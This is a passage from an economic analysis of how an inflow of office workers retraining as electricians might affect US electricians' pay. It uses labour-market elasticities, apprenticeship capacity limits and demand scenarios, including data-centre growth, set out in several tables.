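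Electricians' pay lead over the median worker shrank partly because pay at the bottom of the labour market rose unusually fast after the pandemic, which lifted the median for all workers. Within the trade, too, pay rose faster at the bottom. The pay threshold for the lowest-paid tenth of electricians rose 28 percent, from $33,410 in 2019 to $42,640 in 2025, while the median and the top-tenth threshold each rose only about 12 percent.

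### Is an inflow already lowering pay?

The number of electricians on employers' payrolls grew 6 percent, from 712,580 in May 2023 to 757,220 in May 2025, while their median pay fell 3 percent after inflation. An inflow of workers should produce both changes.

Former office workers can't be the main reason electricians' inflation-adjusted pay fell. Most of the fall came between 2020 and 2023, and ChatGPT wasn't released until November 2022. Anyone who left an office for an apprenticeship in 2023 would still have been training in May 2025. Prices rose very quickly between 2020 and 2023, and multi-year pay agreements would have been slow to catch up.

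New apprentices can lower the median without lowering anybody's pay, because the official figures count them as electricians and they earn less than qualified ones. The opposite happened in Norway, where average pay rose because low-paid painters left. The effect is probably small. In 2024, a quarter of electricians earned less than $48,820 and half earned less than $62,350. If apprentices' share of the trade had grown by five percentage points since 2019, which is a generous assumption, the median would be about $1,400 lower. But electricians' median pay is about $8,700 below where it would be if it had kept up with other workers' pay.

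The pay of the lowest earners is a better indicator of whether newcomers are lowering pay, because beginners compete first with other apprentices. The lowest earners' pay has held up best, which suggests that there is no glut of beginners so far. Herrera's 60-hour weeks suggest that there is no glut of electricians in northern Virginia's data-centre work either, since contractors with too many electricians would cut overtime.

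Other changes could hide the effect of a small inflow of office workers on pay. Data centres are raising demand for workers, and Entrepreneur lists immigration restrictions among the factors reducing supply. If former office workers only replaced immigrants who would otherwise have joined the building trades, pay might not change.

Any change will also be slow to appear in the official survey. Each year's estimates combine three years of responses, although the Bureau of Labor Statistics adjusts older wages to the latest date. Someone who begins a four-year apprenticeship in autumn 2026 will normally first be included as a fully qualified electrician in the May 2031 survey.

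## How large an inflow would lower electricians' pay

The effect of an inflow of office workers on electricians' pay can't yet be measured from pay data, but there is enough evidence for a rough calculation. The United States has 821,000 electricians' jobs, with median pay of $63,190 a year. Suppose 82,100 more people, or 10 percent, became electricians and nothing else changed. Pay would end up about 10 percent ($6,300 a year) lower if the elasticities of demand and supply add up to 1, and about 5 percent ($3,200 a year) lower if they add up to 2.

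Construction wages and salaries rose 3.1 percent in the year to the first quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, so a 5 percent loss that built up over several years would mostly mean smaller raises.

### Choosing the elasticities

In *The Own-Wage Elasticity of Labor Demand*, Lichter, Peichl and Siegloch (2014) collected 1,334 estimates of this elasticity from 151 studies. The average was 0.55, and 83 percent were between 0 and 1. In their main model, demand was 0.33 more elastic in construction than in the economy as a whole, which would put construction at roughly 0.9. That difference is uncertain because it was not statistically significant in three checks that used other methods, two of which found demand to be less elastic in construction.

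Most of the estimates assume that firms keep producing the same amount, so they leave out the extra rewiring that customers would order if it became cheaper. This probably makes the average too low for electricians. But Lichter and colleagues also found signs that researchers and journals favour results showing a strong response, which would make the average too high. A demand elasticity between 0.5 and 1 seems reasonable for electricians.

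The supply elasticity averaged 2.1 across German occupations but was only 0.3 for doctors and pharmacists. Electricians need a licence, so 0.5 to 1 is a cautious range for their supply elasticity too. The two elasticities therefore add up to between 1 and 2.

The Norwegian construction study implies a total of about 1.4, in the middle of this range. At that value, a 10 percent inflow would lower pay by about 7 percent, or $4,500. However, Bratsberg and Raaum interpret their estimate as a movement along employers' demand curve, which would make 1.4 the demand elasticity alone. Adding even 0.5 for supply would then bring the total to nearly 2.

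Economic models often assume more flexibility. Levy Yeyati uses a demand elasticity of 1.5. Böhm and colleagues use 2.1, and adding their average supply elasticity gives 4.2. At 4.2, a 10 percent inflow would lower electricians' pay by only about 2.4 percent, or $1,500. The range from 1 to 2 is therefore more likely to overstate the harm to electricians than to understate it.

### Which newcomers count

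The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects 75,900 more electricians' jobs by 2035. School leavers, helpers and other ordinary entrants are already on their way to filling them, so it would usually be a mistake to subtract these jobs from the inflow of office workers. If the trade grows to 896,900 as projected and 24,000 office workers join on top of that, there will be 920,900 electricians for 896,900 jobs at the projected level of pay. The extra 24,000 can all find work only if pay falls or demand is higher than projected.

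The projection also includes some data-centre demand already, so only demand beyond the projection can offset an inflow. According to the official profile, AI and data centres are expected to increase electricity use, which would create work for electricians on the power grid.

Office workers who take apprenticeships that other people would have had don't count towards the inflow either, because they don't add to the supply of electricians. And if ordinary recruitment falls short of the projection, for example because fewer immigrants arrive, the first office workers to qualify will fill the gap without pushing pay below its projected path.

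### If everyone who wanted to switch could qualify

Suppose 1, 5 or 10 percent of the country's software developers and customer service representatives become electricians over five years. These two occupations have about 4.4 million jobs, more than five times as many as there are for electricians, so even 1 percent of their workers would be a large inflow.

The simple wage formula exaggerates the effect of inflows this big. The tables below use a version that assumes the elasticities stay constant as pay changes:

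new pay = old pay × ((1 + d) / (1 + s))^(1 / (η + ε))

As before, s is the inflow and d is extra demand, but here both are fractions, so 10 percent is 0.1. For a 10 percent inflow, this version gives a fall in pay of 9.1 or 4.7 percent instead of 10 or 5 percent.

| Share who become electricians | People | Inflow | Fall in pay, elasticities add up to 1 | Fall in pay, elasticities add up to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
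| 1% | 43,800 | 5.3% | 5.1% ($3,200) | 2.6% ($1,600) |
| 5% | 219,200 | 26.7% | 21.1% ($13,300) | 11.2% ($7,100) |
| 10% | 438,400 | 53.4% | 34.8% ($22,000) | 19.3% ($12,200) |

Assuming that the same share of both occupations would switch is on the high side, because most developers would lose money by switching. If only customer service representatives switched, the 1 percent scenario would shrink to about 26,700 people, an inflow of 3.2 percent. The estimates in the bottom row are the least reliable, because when foreign workers roughly doubled the workforce in some trades in Finland, pay fell much less than such a calculation would predict.

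### What the training system allows

The two larger scenarios are impossible within five years because there are too few training places. About 32,000 people start electrical apprenticeships each year, the middle of the range estimated earlier, which makes 160,000 places over five years. Ordinary applicants would fill all of them. If the number of places stayed the same, office workers would need more than a quarter of them in the 1 percent scenario and more than all of them in the 5 percent scenario. Any office workers who got places would displace other applicants, so the inflow of additional electricians would be zero in both scenarios.

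An inflow therefore requires extra apprenticeship places. Since 2020, the number of apprentices across the construction trades has grown by over 60 percent in non-union programmes and about 20 percent in union ones. If the two groups were of similar size, the total grew by about 40 percent. Because the growth was gradual, the average number over the period was about 20 percent above the starting level.

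The main estimate rounds this up and assumes that programmes add 25 percent more places than they otherwise would have, or 8,000 extra places a year and 40,000 over five years. If 60 percent of the extra apprentices finish, the trade gains 24,000 electricians, an inflow of 2.9 percent.

This result is the same in all three scenarios, because even in the smallest one 43,800 office workers want the 40,000 extra places. Pay would end up 1.4 to 2.8 percent lower than it otherwise would be, a loss of $900 to $1,800 a year. If the first group started in 2027, the newcomers would qualify between about 2031 and 2036, and annual raises would be roughly 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points smaller during that time.

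| Extra apprenticeships | Extra places over five years | Extra electricians | Fall in pay, elasticities add up to 1 | Fall in pay, elasticities add up to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | None | None |
| 25% (main estimate) | 40,000 | 24,000 | 2.8% ($1,800) | 1.4% ($900) |
| 50% | 80,000 | 48,000 | 5.5% ($3,500) | 2.8% ($1,800) |
| 100% | 160,000 | 96,000 | 10.5% ($6,600) | 5.4% ($3,400) |

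In the 1 percent scenario, there wouldn't be enough office workers to fill the larger programmes. Other people would probably take the remaining places, since union programmes already turn away most applicants.

The completion rate matters less than the number of apprenticeship places. If 80 percent of trainees finished instead of 60 percent, the main estimate of the fall in pay would increase to between 1.9 and 3.8 percent. The number of places doesn't strictly cap the inflow, though, because some newcomers could qualify outside the apprenticeship system and states could shorten the training they require.

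Even the largest fall in this table would leave the trade attractive to call-centre workers. Electricians' median pay would have to drop by 29 percent to match that of customer service representatives. That would take an inflow of 41 percent, or about 338,000 people, if the elasticities add up to 1, and a doubling of the trade if they add up to 2.

Existing electricians have more reason to worry. Each would lose $900 to $1,800 a year, far less than the roughly $27,000 a call-centre agent could gain by qualifying instead of taking a lower-paid office job, but there are 821,000 existing jobs and only 24,000 newcomers. Existing electricians would together lose roughly $0.7 billion to $1.5 billion a year, while the newcomers would gain about $0.6 billion, even if all of them came from call centres. Much of what electricians lost would go to customers as lower prices and to contractors as higher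 profits, so the country would not be poorer by that amount.

### Helpers, apprentices and qualified electricians

The effects would vary widely around these averages within the trade, and helpers would face competition first. In the 5 percent scenario, about 179,000 office workers would not get one of the extra places. If one in ten of them looked for work as helpers instead, about 18,000 more people would be competing for those jobs.

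Kazaz (2013), in *The Effect of Labor Migration on Native Wages*, extended the Norwegian research to 2011 and found that the least educated construction workers tended to lose most from immigration. American helpers are probably in a similar position. However, according to Lichter and colleagues, employers' demand for low-skilled workers is more elastic than their demand for workers in general, so contractors would hire more helpers as helpers' pay fell. If the elasticities for helpers add up to 2, a 10 percent increase in their number would lower their pay by about 5 percent.

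New helpers would at least enter construction during a shortage. Chamout reports that US construction has half as many unskilled helpers as in 1999 and that unskilled occupations have had the biggest pay rises. Chamout also found that changes in labourers' pay tend to spread to trades that start work later in a project. If pay cuts spread as rises do, competition for unskilled jobs could lower electricians' pay before any office worker qualified.

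The table below gives separate results for apprentices and qualified electricians under the main estimate. The figures for the training period use the earlier model, in which apprentices receive a tenth of the trade's wages. For the years after training, the calculation counts everyone who qualified in the past five years, about 12 percent of the trade, as newly qualified. It uses a guess of 10 for the elasticity of substitution between them and more experienced electricians, which means contractors regard the two groups as close substitutes.

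| Group | Period | Change in pay |
|---|---|---|
| Apprentices who can do much of a qualified electrician's work | During training | −9% |
| Apprentices who need close supervision | During training | −35% |
| Experienced electricians | During training | −2% to +2% |
| Newly qualified electricians | After the extra apprentices qualify | −3% to −5% |
| Experienced electricians | After the extra apprentices qualify | −1% to −3% |

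A 35 percent fall in apprentices' pay is very unlikely. It would cut a starting wage of $17.71 an hour to about $11.50, and union programmes tie apprentices' pay to the journey-level rate. The figure mainly shows how reluctant contractors would be to hire 25 percent more beginners without more work for them. The extra places in the main estimate will therefore probably appear only if demand grows or the government helps pay for them.

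Among licensed electricians, the newly qualified would probably lose the most pay, because they would all be competing for entry-level jobs at the same time. This group would include the retrained office workers, so part of the pay cut would fall on them.

### If newcomers spread across the construction trades

Not everyone who follows the advice to learn a trade would choose electrical work. Electrical apprentices make up roughly 43 percent of all construction apprentices. If the same share of office workers chose electrical work, only about 19,000 people in the 1 percent scenario would want to become electricians. The expanded programmes would have room for all of them, and about 11,000 would finish. Electricians' pay would fall by 0.7 to 1.4 percent, half as much as in the main estimate.

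In the 5 percent scenario, spreading out across trades would not help electricians. About 94,000 people would still want the 40,000 extra electrical places, so the same 24,000 would qualify. Electricians' pay could fall slightly more, because fewer of them could move to other trades. If that reduced the sum of the two elasticities from 2 to 1.5, pay would fall by 1.9 percent instead of 1.4 percent.

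### If data centres need more electricians, or far fewer

If data centres and the power grid needed just 24,000 more electricians than officially projected, the extra jobs would absorb the inflow in the main estimate without lowering anyone's pay. That is about a third of the growth the Bureau of Labor Statistics already expects by 2035. Existing electricians would still miss out on the raises that a shortage would have brought.

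The next table combines the main estimate with two much larger surprises in demand. In one, demand for electricians grows twice as much as projected. In the other, data-centre building collapses and demand in 2035 is no higher than in 2025.

| Growth in demand by 2035 | Change in pay, elasticities add up to 1 | Change in pay, elasticities add up to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the projection | +6.1% (+$3,900) | +3.0% (+$1,900) |
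| As projected | −2.8% (−$1,800) | −1.4% (−$900) |
| None | −11.8% (−$7,500) | −6.1% (−$3,900) |

Most of the loss in the bottom row comes from the lack of growth in demand, which would leave pay 4.7 to 9.2 percent below its projected path even if nobody retrained. Where union contracts fix the hourly rate, electricians would lose hours of work instead. A sudden collapse in demand could also cause larger losses at first than these figures, because Lichter and colleagues found that employers respond less to lower wages in the short run.

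Demand is therefore the most important input for electricians' pay overall, but the effect of office workers depends most on the number of extra apprenticeships. Under the main estimate, raising the share of office workers who want to switch from 1 percent to 10 percent makes no difference to pay, whereas doubling apprenticeships instead of adding 25 percent makes the fall in pay almost four times as large. The elasticities matter less, since raising their total from 1 to 2 only halves the effect.

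Contractors also take on more apprentices when they are busy, so training places increase with demand. The worst outcome for electricians would be a boom that doubled the number of apprenticeships and ended before the apprentices qualified. With 96,000 extra electricians and no growth in demand, pay would end up 10 to 19 percent lower, or $6,200 to $11,800 less a year. Even then, the typical electrician would earn at least $51,000, more than the typical customer service representative earns now.
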